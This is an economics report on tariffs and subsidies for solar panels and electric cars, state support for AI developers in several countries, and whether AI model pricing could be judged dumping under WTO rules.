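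Gerarden and colleagues estimate that the tariffs cost the United States $18.8 billion overall. Buyers, manufacturers and the treasury together gained $9 billion, but extra local air pollution caused $27.8 billion in damage, a figure the economists regard as an upper bound. The $9 billion gain includes tariff revenue and $10.1 billion that the government saved in tax credits because people installed less solar power. It would be odd to credit the tariffs with that saving, since Congress could have saved the money by cutting the tax credit. When the economists removed both the credit and the pollution from the model, the tariffs still cost the country $2.7 billion. The tariffs therefore caused a net loss in both estimates, but its size depends heavily on the value of cleaner air.

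The effect on jobs was also negative. Between 2014 and 2020, the tariffs added an estimated 106,000 job-years in manufacturing and removed 434,000 in installation. A job-year is one job for one year, so this amounts to an average of about 15,000 factory jobs gained and 62,000 installation jobs lost over the period. The calculation ignores workers who found jobs in other industries.

Even the estimated gain in factory jobs is probably too high. The same method implies that a production subsidy costing $0.4 billion would have added $3.6 billion in factory wages. At seven cents a watt, $0.4 billion would subsidize about 6 gigawatts of panels, which would have sold for roughly $3 billion, and wages cannot exceed the value of the product for long. The estimate is probably too high because the method divides all solar manufacturing jobs, including some unrelated to panels, by the number of panels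 made.

### Tariffs that pay for subsidies

A government can also use tariff revenue to support domestic producers. In *From Trade War to Green Transition*, Barwick, Collison and colleagues (2026) examined this idea for electric cars. They estimated demand from car sales in 13 countries between 2004 and 2023, then simulated how carmakers would set prices under different policies. They measured welfare as the sum of the benefits to buyers, domestic carmakers' profits, government revenue and the environmental gain from replacing petrol cars.

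Hardly any Chinese electric cars are on sale in the United States, so the economists simulated the arrival of China's ten best-selling models. With a 2.5% tariff, these models would take nearly 70% of US electric car sales, and the country would lose about 87,000 jobs in car manufacturing. With a 102.5% tariff, they would still take about 31%. If the simulation is right, the ban on Chinese software in connected cars does more than the tariff to keep Chinese cars out.

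The best policy that paid for itself combined a 25% tariff with a subsidy of about $7,500 for each electric car made by a domestic company. Compared with the present near-ban, it would benefit the United States by $45.3 billion a year. American buyers would gain $43.1 billion, and the environmental benefit would be worth $5.5 billion. American carmakers would lose $3.2 billion in profits, and car factories would lose about 52,000 jobs. Tesla would gain from the subsidy, while European, Japanese and Korean carmakers would lose sales in the American market.

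Combining the tariff with the subsidy works because they pass through to prices differently. Chinese carmakers would absorb part of the tariff by cutting their margins, so American buyers would pay less than a dollar more for each dollar the treasury collected. Each dollar of subsidy would lower the price of an American electric car by more than a dollar, because lower prices attract more price-sensitive buyers, giving carmakers a reason to cut their margins too.

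Most of the $45.3 billion gain comes from letting the cars in. Welfare rose by more than $30 billion in every simulation that allowed them, whatever the tariff. The estimates also depend on how much Americans would like cars they have never been able to buy. The main effects were roughly half as large when the simulations instead used the ten Chinese-made car models that sell best in Europe.

The estimates for Europe could be based on cars already on sale. The table shows them for six EU countries, including Germany, France and Spain, in billions of dollars a year.

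| Policy towards Chinese electric cars | Buyers | EU carmakers | EU revenue | Total, with environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of October 2024 | −2.22 | +1.15 | +1.41 | −0.11 |
| Minimum prices at the same level | −2.22 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.52 |
| Ban | −5.64 | +2.57 | −1.15 | −5.00 |

The duties nearly break even for the EU. If it spent the revenue on subsidies for electric cars made by its own companies, it would gain $1.23 billion overall. Minimum prices are much worse for the EU, because buyers pay just as much but Chinese exporters keep the $1.41 billion that the duties would have raised. The EU has been discussing such price undertakings with Chinese carmakers, and to make up for the lost revenue it would have to get something worthwhile in return, such as investment or an end to China's retaliation.

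The model predicted that the duties would cut sales of Chinese brands already in the EU by 56%. Barwick and colleagues then compared those brands' actual registrations in 2024 and 2025 with an estimate of what they would have been without the duties, and found that they were 57% lower. This is a better test than most trade models undergo. The lower registrations do not conflict with the growth in China's total exports of battery cars to the EU, because those exports include Teslas and brands that arrived later. However, the simulation overstates some of the duties because it applies a rate of 35.3% to all Chinese brands outside BYD and the Geely group, while many cooperating companies pay 20.7%.

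In the model, the best tariff also differs by country. It is 37.5% for Germany, which had 61 domestic electric car models to protect, and 17.5% for Spain, which had none. Spain gains from a tariff only because Chinese exporters absorb part of it. But EU members have to share one trade policy, and Germany voted against the duties. Its government evidently gave more weight to its carmakers' business in China than to the profits they might gain at home.

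India's case is slightly different because its government wants a larger solar industry for its own sake. *Mixing Tariffs and Subsidies for Industrial Policy Objectives in Oligopolistic Markets* (Garg and Saxena, 2025) uses data on panel imports, solar projects and the auctions in which developers bid to sell electricity to look for the cheapest way to raise domestic output by a given amount. When India introduced its duties, pre-tariff import prices fell, which means foreign manufacturers absorbed part of the cost.

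For increases in India's domestic output below 8%, a tariff alone worked best. For larger increases, a tariff combined with a subsidy was better. A 15% increase would require a 40% tariff, a 21% subsidy, or a 25% tariff with an 11% subsidy. The tariff alone would raise welfare by about $20 million, the subsidy alone by about $14 million, and the combination by more than either. A very high tariff raises little revenue because it stops most imports, so lowering it somewhat and adding a subsidy brings in more money for the same domestic output.

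A subsidy alone was never the best choice in this model, because a small tariff always captured some foreign profit. That conclusion weakens if cleaner air counts as a benefit, because a tariff reduces the total amount of solar power. The simulations also stop at a 15% increase and reflect a period when Indian companies supplied only about a tenth of the market. India's government wants 65 gigawatts of manufacturing capacity, a much larger change than any in the simulations.

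The car and India studies are more favourable to tariffs than the American solar studies, probably because there was more foreign profit to capture. BYD has charged far more for some models in Europe than in China, so it had room to cut its margins. Solar manufacturers often had thin margins or none, and they could move their factories. The car study assumes that factories stay where they are, so if BYD supplies Europe from Hungary, the EU will collect less revenue from the duty than the study predicts.

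### What happened to the solar manufacturers

Many Western solar companies failed before the first American duties took effect. Evergreen Solar, SpectraWatt and Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in August and September 2011, as panel prices collapsed. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest cell maker, filed for bankruptcy in April 2012, and the Korean group Hanwha bought it. Chinese competition was a major cause, but not the only one. Solyndra had designed its tube-shaped panels to avoid silicon when silicon was expensive, and lost that advantage when silicon became cheap. German manufacturers also lost customers as European governments cut their support for solar power.

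The duties did not save the companies that asked for them. SolarWorld won two cases in the United States and benefited from the minimum price in Europe, yet its German parent became insolvent in 2017. SunPower bought SolarWorld's Oregon factory in 2018 and closed it in 2021. Suniva, which made cells and panels in Georgia, entered bankruptcy in April 2017, days before it asked for the safeguard. It obtained a 30% tariff on competing imports, but its cell factory stayed shut until 2024.

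Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the US government pays solar manufacturers directly through a production tax credit, known as 45X after its section of the tax code. A company earns seven cents per watt for a panel made in the United States, four cents per watt for a cell, $12 per square metre of wafer and $3 per kilogram of polysilicon. American capacity to assemble panels rose from less than 10 gigawatts a year in 2022 to more than 50 in early 2025. Import duties were in force throughout and may have helped, but they had already been in place for a decade without producing a similar increase.

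The credits did much less for the earlier stages of production. In early 2025, the country could make only about 2 gigawatts of cells a year, so most of its new panel factories depended on imported cells. A cell factory costs more and takes longer to build than an assembly line. The safeguard's tariff-free quota for imported cells also favoured assembly. Gerarden and colleagues had found the same weakness after the earlier duties, when foreign companies invested in assembly but hardly anyone made cells or wafers.

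The United States is trying tariffs again at the start of the supply chain. Norman (2026), in *US Policy Focus*, reports that the government announced Section 232 tariffs in August 2026, to take effect in December. In September it also limited polysilicon imports so that companies could not stockpile before then.

Gerarden and colleagues simulated replacing the tariffs with the seven-cent panel credit. In the simulation, the credit raised employment in both factories and installation. The United States roughly broke even, and the world gained $1.3 billion, mostly from lower carbon emissions. With a subsidy that had the same total cost but was open to panels from any country, the world would have gained $4.5 billion, because the money would have paid for more panels. The United States would also have done better under that subsidy, though American manufacturers would not.

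First Solar, the main American survivor, avoided the problem that ruined its competitors because it makes thin-film panels from cadmium telluride, which need no polysilicon. The American solar duties cover only silicon products, so the company could import panels from its factories in Malaysia and Vietnam without paying them. It also makes a whole panel in one factory, so it earns the credits for wafer, cell and panel, which total about 17 cents per watt. For 2024 it forecast about $1 billion in credits, roughly half of its expected gross profit.

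In the third quarter of 2026, First Solar's sales fell 23% from a year earlier to $1.23 billion (*First Solar cuts sales forecast as tariff uncertainty slows orders*, 2026), but its profit rose to $571 million (dpa-AFX, *First Solar, Inc. Bottom Line Advances In Q3*, 2026). That profit was 46% of sales, a margin that almost certainly depends on the credits. *First Solar reaffirms 2026 outlook as backlog reaches 45.1GW* (Ojha, 2026) puts the company's orders at 45.1 gigawatts in July. That is nearly as much as the whole country installed in 2024. The first article's headline suggests that even a protected company can lose orders when its customers don't know what the next duty will be.

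American production credits did not save every manufacturer that sought them. The Swiss company Meyer Burger closed its German panel factory in 2024 and moved the work to Arizona, partly to earn the credits. It lost its largest customer, shut the Arizona plant in May 2025 and became insolvent soon afterwards. Europe, which let its duties lapse in 2018 and has no equivalent credit, now makes few panels.

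### European carmakers in 2026

European carmakers are in a much stronger position than solar manufacturers were in 2012 because they still sell most of the cars in their home market. But they were struggling in late 2026 as Chinese brands gained ground in plug-in hybrids and BYD cut its prices in Germany.

Barwick and colleagues estimate that the EU's import duties on battery cars raise EU carmakers' profits by $1.15 billion a year, a small amount for an industry of this size. European import duties can't bring back the customers Volkswagen has lost in China, where its sales fell from about 4.2 million cars in 2019 to 2.9 million in 2024. In December 2024, Volkswagen agreed with its unions to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030.

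European carmakers also disagree about whether the duties help them. BMW builds electric Minis in China and pays the duty when it imports them, so it challenged the duties in court in 2025, as did several Chinese companies. Renault makes most of its electric cars in Europe and sells very few cars in China, so it would benefit more from protection and retaliation would hurt it less.

### The best case for protection

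A temporary duty could be worthwhile if it gave domestic companies time to learn. Patents and productivity rose in the Chinese cities that subsidized solar, which shows that government support can lead to such learning. All four tariff studies leave it out. Garg and Saxena expect that including it would make subsidies useful at smaller targets, because companies would have another reason to expand.

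The American solar record offers little support for the learning argument. Gerarden and colleagues tested whether a country's costs fell as its solar industry grew, and found no clear effect once they compared costs with output two quarters or a year earlier. Their test could easily miss slower learning. More importantly, the duties led to so little cell and wafer production that American companies had few chances to learn. The production credits may do better, but only if companies build cell and wafer factories before the credits begin to phase out in 2030.

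Security of supply is a stronger argument. China makes more than 80% of the world's output at each main stage of solar production, so a war, an embargo or an accident there could cut off most of the supply. Domestic factories provide some insurance against this, but none of the four studies estimates its value, which varies widely between products. An embargo on panels would delay new solar farms while existing panels kept working for decades, but a shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop a car factory within weeks. The insurance is also worth little if the duties merely move production to Chinese-owned factories in Southeast Asia that use Chinese wafers, as the American duties mostly did.

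The models show how large the benefits from security and learning would have to be to justify each policy, though they can't measure the actual benefits. Barwick and colleagues estimate that benefits of a little over $0.1 billion a year in the six countries would offset the losses from the EU's duties, while a ban would require $5 billion. For the American near-ban to match the best combination of tariff and subsidy, the benefits would have to be about $45 billion a year, or perhaps half that under less optimistic assumptions about demand for Chinese cars. All these thresholds would be higher if the models included retaliation, such as China's duties on European brandy and pork.

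## How governments support AI developers

Makers of solar panels and electric cars received cheap loans, land and inputs for the factories that later produced the surplus. AI developers get some of the same help, but most of the public money that researchers can trace goes into chips, data centres and company shares. Little of it pays directly for training a model or answering a customer's requests. China supports AI developers through more channels than any other country, yet American companies spend several times as much on AI, nearly all of it private money.

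As with solar panels and electric vehicles, government support for AI developers is a subsidy only if it gives the company a benefit it could not get on the market. Government share purchases are harder to judge by this test than cheap land or electricity, because under WTO rules a government confers no benefit if it invests on terms private investors would also accept, however much it invests.

### State funds and shareholders in China

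In the foreword to their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee write that leading Chinese developers are operating at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. They describe a strategy of making foreign customers dependent first and charging them later, and cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen give no amounts for the three kinds of support, but their claims can be partly checked against share registers and fund announcements.

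China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries that Beijing favours, had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, according to Wang. Nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to companies connected with AI. Local funds draw on taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and banks, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private investors have retreated. Wency Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from 79% in 2021.

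Governments may not pay out all the money they commit, and headline figures often include money the state hopes to attract from others. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress about a new $138 billion national venture fund (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Wang puts the fund itself at 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion. The larger figure is the amount officials want it to mobilise, including regional and private capital.

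Government shareholdings in China's AI start-ups vary more than the chairmen's summary suggests. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) used Chinese company filings to trace the ownership of five leading start-ups. It found that 18 government bodies, none of which is listed as a direct shareholder, own 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, and the city of Yangzhou holds about 1%. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University owns another 3.5%. Shanghai state investors joined StepFun's latest funding round, but the size of their stake is unknown.

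Reports of a funding round can be misleading, as DeepSeek's case shows. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that a state chip fund would lead the company's first outside investment, worth up to $7.35 billion, and described the money as a cheque from the Chinese government. After the round, WireScreen found that the state held only 0.28%, which would be worth roughly $130 million at the reported valuation of $45–50 billion. The stake may matter more than its size suggests, because on the reported terms it is the only outside stake with a vote. By October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion more, with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

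Many of these investments would probably not count as subsidies under the WTO's test. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, so private companies were evidently willing to buy similar shares. An investment by a pension fund that wants a return is also a weak example of state aid. Investments with a redemption clause are closer to loans than gifts, because the company must buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture deals contain such a clause.

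The case for treating a state investment as a subsidy is stronger where cities invest to attract a company. In March 2025, state-owned companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about $250 million into Zhipu within a few weeks. Local funds often require a company to bring business back to the area, and a private investor would have no reason to pay for that.

Share capital lets a developer sell below full cost for longer, without making it cheaper to train or run a model. Selling below cost is closer to what the House chairmen allege.

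### Computing vouchers, power and public customers

Vouchers for computing power are the clearest subsidy. The city of Beijing has committed 100 million yuan ($15 million) a year to companies that offer large AI models, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year and pays up to 50% of a company's computing costs. Its vouchers mainly lower the cost of training. Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes.

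The vouchers are small by the AI industry's standards. Zhipu, which is based in Beijing, spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, and the city's whole voucher budget would have covered less than 5% of that. A voucher could make much more difference to a university spin-off adapting somebody else's model.

Cheap electricity lowers the cost of both training and running a model. Some Chinese provinces offered to halve cloud companies' power bills for data centres with Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. If a Chinese chip uses 40% more, a company with a half-price tariff still pays 70% of what it would have paid to power foreign chips at the full price. Part of the subsidy therefore offsets the extra electricity use that results from American export controls and Beijing's preference for domestic chips, but a trade investigator would count the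 whole discount as a subsidy.

No comparable figures exist for loans or for the land that local officials can supply cheaply for data centres. Chinese banks had lent 3.27 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology companies by the end of 2024, 21.2% more than a year earlier, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That total covers all technology, not just AI, and without the interest rates it is impossible to say how much of it was a subsidy.

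Chinese governments are also customers of AI developers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 72 local agencies had adapted DeepSeek's models for their own use by March 2025. A purchase is a subsidy only if the agency overpays, and these agencies could download the models for free. But public orders help a developer spread its training costs over more customers. The paper concludes that state support for open models has mostly created favourable conditions, such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure, and that DeepSeek achieved its early success with little or no direct aid.

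### Why chipmakers receive more

The largest traceable sums go to chips. China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about 687 billion in all. It has backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, memory makers and equipment suppliers. The 60 billion yuan fund that Beijing set up for AI in 2025 is less than a tenth as large and can also invest in hardware. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* predicts that state money will remain focused on chips even if Beijing becomes more aggressive.

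A grant or cheap capital for a chipmaker can subsidise that company. Whether it also subsidises an AI developer depends on the price of the chip, much as the European Commission's largest finding on cars depended on the price of batteries. So far the benefit to developers seems limited. Chinese chips took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, Chan reports, but they remain well behind Nvidia's in performance, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment make them more expensive to produce. State support may have made these chips available without making them cheap. If output grows as planned, the same factories could later lower the cost of training and running models.

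### Idle data centres and scarce chips

Chinese local governments have repeated the first part of the solar pattern. Wang describes officials who change posts every three to five years and need visible results before they move on. Between 2023 and 2024, local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects, many of them outside the western provinces where Beijing wanted to use cheap power. They have since abandoned more than 100, but the competition continues. Frank Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (July 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning data centres from some large cities.

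The second part has so far turned out differently. In November 2026, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (Study Times, 2026) explained how machines can sit idle during a shortage. Older data centres with low-power racks risk a surplus, while advanced computing power for AI is in short supply. Large internet companies keep their best chips fully occupied. Investment companies owned by local governments bought weaker chips to enter the market early, often without finding customers first, and moving software onto those chips is difficult and expensive. Study Times is the newspaper of the Communist Party school that trains officials, so its criticism of local governments carries some weight.

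This supports both Wang's account of idle data centres and BOFIT's account of scarcity. Rhodium adds to the evidence of scarcity, reporting that Tencent's investment trended lower in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. A surplus solar panel worked as well as any other and could be sold in Europe, but a data centre full of unsuitable chips can't do much to lower the price of tokens. The concern in Study Times is instead the debt that such a data centre leaves with local governments.

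A shortage of chips may not prevent a surplus of computing power for long. An empty data centre still has a building and a power connection, so its owner can install better machines. Rhodium reports that supplies from SMIC rose in 2026 and that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China resumed in August. Chinese manufacturers aim to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. If they succeed, local governments could have more useful computing power than they need, which would make the comparison with solar factories much closer. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that Beijing has begun to monitor computing power nationwide, which may help it find customers for idle machines. Utilisation rates for each type of chip would show whether a surplus was forming.

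China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. Numerous developers soon shut down or changed their business. The exit of a start-up that rents its computers causes less local trouble than that of a solar manufacturer, because there is no factory for a mayor to keep open.

The solar pattern seems clearer in machines that use AI. Wang counts more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, and at least 45 localities have announced industrial parks for drones. Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that this excess helps China because cheap cars, drones and robots collect data that improves their software. The argument is plausible for driver assistance but less relevant to language models, which learn mostly from text.

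### The United States

American support for AI also favours chips. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, about as much as the third phase of China's Big Fund. This included a $6.6 billion grant for the factories in Arizona where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes AI chips. The grant is a subsidy to TSMC, but it mainly offsets the higher cost of building in the United States, so it probably doesn't make the chips cheaper than those from Taiwan.

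In August 2025 the government also bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants it had already awarded, which Intel would otherwise have received without giving up shares. The government paid $20.47 a share, less than the market price, so the deal gave Intel no benefit under the test for share purchases.

Tax breaks for data centres are closer to a subsidy for AI itself. More than 30 states exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax, and Virginia and Texas have each been giving up around $1 billion a year. Where the tax is 6%, a company saves $60 million on $1 billion of servers, whether it uses them to train models or run them. A federal law of July 2025 also lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the first year instead of over several. The earlier deduction is worth about $2.6 million on $100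 million of chips, assuming an 8% cost of capital. Companies in every industry can take this deduction, so it would not normally justify a countervailing duty, which requires a subsidy limited to certain companies or industries.

The US government also supports electricity supply. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. If the interest rate was below the market rate, Constellation received a subsidy. Microsoft benefits only if the loan lowered the price in its contract or made the restart possible.

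The federal government supports AI developers by buying their products, but it has paid very little for some of them. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for a dollar. The companies were then subsidising the government, presumably in the hope that agencies would keep using the products at a higher price.

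Direct help for American open models is still mostly a proposal. The House committees recommend building an American alternative to Chinese models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Republicans were requesting free access to federal computers for open-weight developers, which would be much the same kind of subsidy as Beijing's vouchers.

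### Europe and the Gulf

The EU concentrates on computing centres. Its AI Factories, built around public supercomputers, give start-ups and smaller companies free computing time for research and development. This subsidy lowers the cost of training or adapting a model, but it does little to lower the cost of serving customers because the companies have to run their commercial products elsewhere.

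The planned AI gigafactories are larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them. By November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was speaking of seven, for about €30 billion. Much of that would be private money. The EU budget can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must contribute at least as much. If equipment accounted for the whole €30 billion, the EU's share would be at most about €5 billion. Developers would receive a subsidy only if the centres charged them less than commercial cloud companies do.

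European governments own few AI developers. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, holds shares in Mistral, the leading European developer, but it invested alongside private funds.

In the Gulf, governments act mainly as investors, and much of their money goes to American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round of February 2026. It has also invested in OpenAI and reportedly committed about $7 billion to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI, also in February 2026. Private investors paid the same share prices, so these investments would be hard to call subsidies. They still help developers finance losses, as state shareholders do in China.

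Domestic support is less transparent. Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 are building large data centres with state backing, and their governments control much of the land and energy the data centres need. Calculating the subsidy would require the prices in the companies' land and power contracts, which neither government publishes in full.

### Known support and total spending

Rhodium projects that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. The table compares the main kinds of support, but its amounts cannot be added together because some are annual, some cover many years and some include private money.

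| Support | Known amount | Subsidy to the AI developer? | Cost it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers in Beijing and Shenzhen | up to 600 million yuan ($90 million) a year | yes | mostly training |
| Half-price power in three Chinese provinces | not published | yes, if the developer runs the data centre or pays less rent | both |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan in total | only on better than private terms | neither |
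| China's Big Fund for chips | 687 billion yuan since 2014 | only if chips become cheaper | little so far |
| US CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion in total | only if chips become cheaper | probably neither |
| Data-centre tax exemptions in Virginia and Texas | around $1 billion a year each | yes, if the developer owns the servers or pays less rent | both |
| EU gigafactories | about €30 billion, partly private | only if they undercut commercial prices | both, mainly training |
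| Gulf stakes in American developers | at least several billion dollars | no, on private terms | neither |

The vouchers come to less than 0.1% of China's projected investment for 2026. If the national AI fund spent all its money on AI infrastructure, evenly over ten years, it would contribute about 0.6% of that investment each year. Based on the published figures, direct state aid can cover only a small share of what Chinese companies spend.

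China's investment total includes three state-owned telephone companies, one of which, China Mobile, is building data-centre parks that will draw around a gigawatt of power. If these companies rent computing power to developers below the market price, part of the spending counted as investment is a subsidy. This would be the closest parallel to the cheap batteries in the European electric car case. No investigator has yet compared what Chinese developers pay for computing power with a market benchmark.

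Companies may also need more help soon. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan in cash left after investment in 2025, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. At five large American companies, the same measure fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies have borrowed heavily on the bond market to fund their investment, but Chinese AI companies have hardly done so yet. A fall in share prices would therefore put more pressure on Beijing to decide which developers to support.

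### Who keeps a subsidy for computing or model use

Even a genuine subsidy may not benefit the company the government wants to help. When the supply of computing power is fixed, vouchers can raise its price instead. Suppose all the machines in a city rent for 100 yuan an hour, and the city begins to pay half of every bill. Customers who were willing to pay 100 yuan can now offer 200, and the owners of the machines collect the extra 100. If customers without vouchers compete for the same machines, the price rises less, but any extra hours for companies with vouchers are taken from the other customers.

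Qian and colleagues model a single AI developer that can change its prices in response to a subsidy. The developer sells fine-tuning (further training on a company's own data) and use of the finished model to two competing companies. Each company decides how much to spend on fine-tuning and then sells an application, such as a legal assistant, to consumers. A government subsidy for computing power makes fine-tuning cheaper, which could lead to better applications.

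In a market with one AI developer and two competing application companies, subsidising computing power benefits consumers only when the costs of computing and of preparing data are already fairly low. In some of those cases, the developer and both application companies also earn more. When costs are high, policies that strengthen price competition between the applications work better. As computing gets cheaper, a subsidy that previously failed to help consumers can start to benefit them. However, governments are most tempted to subsidise computing power when it is scarce and expensive.

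*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a subsidy for using a model rather than for computing power. In the paper's scenario, an established developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its model. An application company adapts the model and can switch to a rival in the second period, though experience with the first model makes staying cheaper. Openness makes adaptation easier, but some of what the developer discloses also helps the application company adapt the rival's model.

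The developer has three sensible strategies, which the paper calls Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, it charges a high fee and opens the model fully, accepting that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it charges a high fee but limits openness to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee and allows more openness, so that the customer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay.

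A small subsidy can benefit everyone if it moves the developer from Defend to Harvest, because the model becomes fully open. It can do harm if the developer would otherwise have charged a low fee. The subsidy increases use of the model, which makes a high fee more profitable, so the developer may switch from Dominate to Defend. Suppose the developer charged $1.00 per million tokens before the government offered to pay 20 cents of the fee. If it raises the fee to $1.30, the application company pays $1.10, ten cents more than before, for a model that is now harder to adapt. In this case the fee rises by more than the subsidy, and society is worse off even before counting the government's spending.

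Both results are theoretical and depend on a developer that can set its own fee. A company that downloads an open-weight model under a free licence pays no fee that the developer could raise, and if it rents computers from one of several competing hosts, each host has a reason to pass on part of the subsidy. Free time on a public supercomputer also avoids the developer's fee. So a government that wants to help application companies would probably get more of its money to them by subsidising computing power for open models than by paying part of their bills for a closed model, provided that enough suitable chips are available.

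## What AI models cost, and whether their prices could be called dumping

An AI developer pays for research and training before it sells anything, so the full cost of a token depends heavily on how many tokens it sells. The same price can therefore count as dumping one year and not the next. DeepSeek seems to charge several times what its models cost to run, but in early 2026 it did not sell enough to cover its other costs. Its prices are lower than the highest American ones probably mostly because its models are smaller and more efficient.

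### Fixed costs and serving costs

Suppose a developer spends F on research and training for a model, and serving a million tokens costs it c. If it sells Q million tokens over the model's life, the full cost of each million is:

full cost = c + F ÷ Q

In an invented example, F is $100 million and c is $0.50. If the developer sells 100 trillion tokens, the fixed cost is $1.00 per million tokens, so the full cost is $1.50 per million. At 200 trillion tokens, the full cost falls to $1.00. A price of $1.00 per million is therefore a third below full cost at the lower volume and equal to full cost at the higher one.

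Volume matters less for panels and cars, because most of their cost is materials, parts and labour. The imaginary car cost €20,000, including €5,000 for the factory. If the factory sold twice as many, the €5,000 would halve and each car would cost €17,500. That saves an eighth, compared with a third for the AI model.

Copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model does cost money, contrary to the common claim that AI, like other software, has a marginal cost of zero. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a test of Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The server processed about 4 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens an hour. At a rental price of $8.99 an hour per chip, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost almost $18. Moonshot probably pays less, since it can spread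 requests over many machines and does not have to rent at retail prices.

Nearly all of that $18 pays for the machine. If the server and its cooling draw 20 kilowatts and power costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to $2 an hour, under 3% of the rent. So once a developer has bought its chips, an extra token costs very little in a quiet hour, but in a busy hour it takes up computing time that another customer would have paid for.

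### How the dumping test would work

Investigators normally compare the export price with the home price, so the imaginary developer seems not to be dumping if it charges $1.00 in both markets. But the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets investigators disregard home sales below full cost if those sales are substantial, continue for an extended period and would not recover costs within a reasonable time. Investigators can then compare the export price with a home price constructed from costs plus a normal profit.

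At 100 trillion tokens, the home price is below the full cost of $1.50. Adding a 10% profit gives a constructed price of $1.65, so the developer would be dumping by 65% of its export price. At 200 trillion tokens, the same home price covers the full cost, so investigators would use it and find no dumping.

The result also depends on the period over which the fixed cost is spread. The agreement requires investigators to adjust for one-off costs that benefit later production. If they spread the $100 million over two years, with sales of 100 trillion tokens in each, the full cost is $1.00 and there is no dumping. The right period for a language model is unclear. DeepSeek launched its V4-Pro model in April 2026 and stopped serving it in September, which suggests a short one. But some of the research behind V4-Pro presumably went into its successors.

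American investigators usually treat China as a non-market economy and value a producer's inputs at another country's prices. This normally raises the calculated cost, but it could lower it for AI, because computing power may be cheaper in a country that can buy Nvidia's chips freely than in China.

There is little sign that DeepSeek charges foreigners less than customers in China. In April, DeepSeek charged 2 yuan per million output tokens for V4-Flash, its smaller model, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek-V4 Unveiled*. The dollar price was nearly the same, at $0.28.

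Since August, however, DeepSeek has charged twice as much at peak times, which *Models & Pricing* defines as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays. An office in Shanghai mostly pays the peak price during its working day, while an office in New York pays half as much because it is night in China. At any given moment, though, customers in both countries pay the same price. Comparing average prices could make the difference look like dumping by 100%, but the agreement requires investigators to compare sales made as close together in time as possible.

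The result would also depend on which months were chosen. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). In August, DeepSeek raised the price of a million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times.

### When the weights are free

Even if trade law covers downloads, this test is hard to apply to open weights. A free model has a price of zero both at home and abroad, so comparing the two prices shows no dumping. Comparing the export price with constructed cost does, because any developer that spent money on a model and gives it away is selling below cost. Where there is no export price, investigators can work one out from the first resale to an independent buyer. But an independent host sells the tokens it produces by running the weights on its own machines, not the weights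 themselves.

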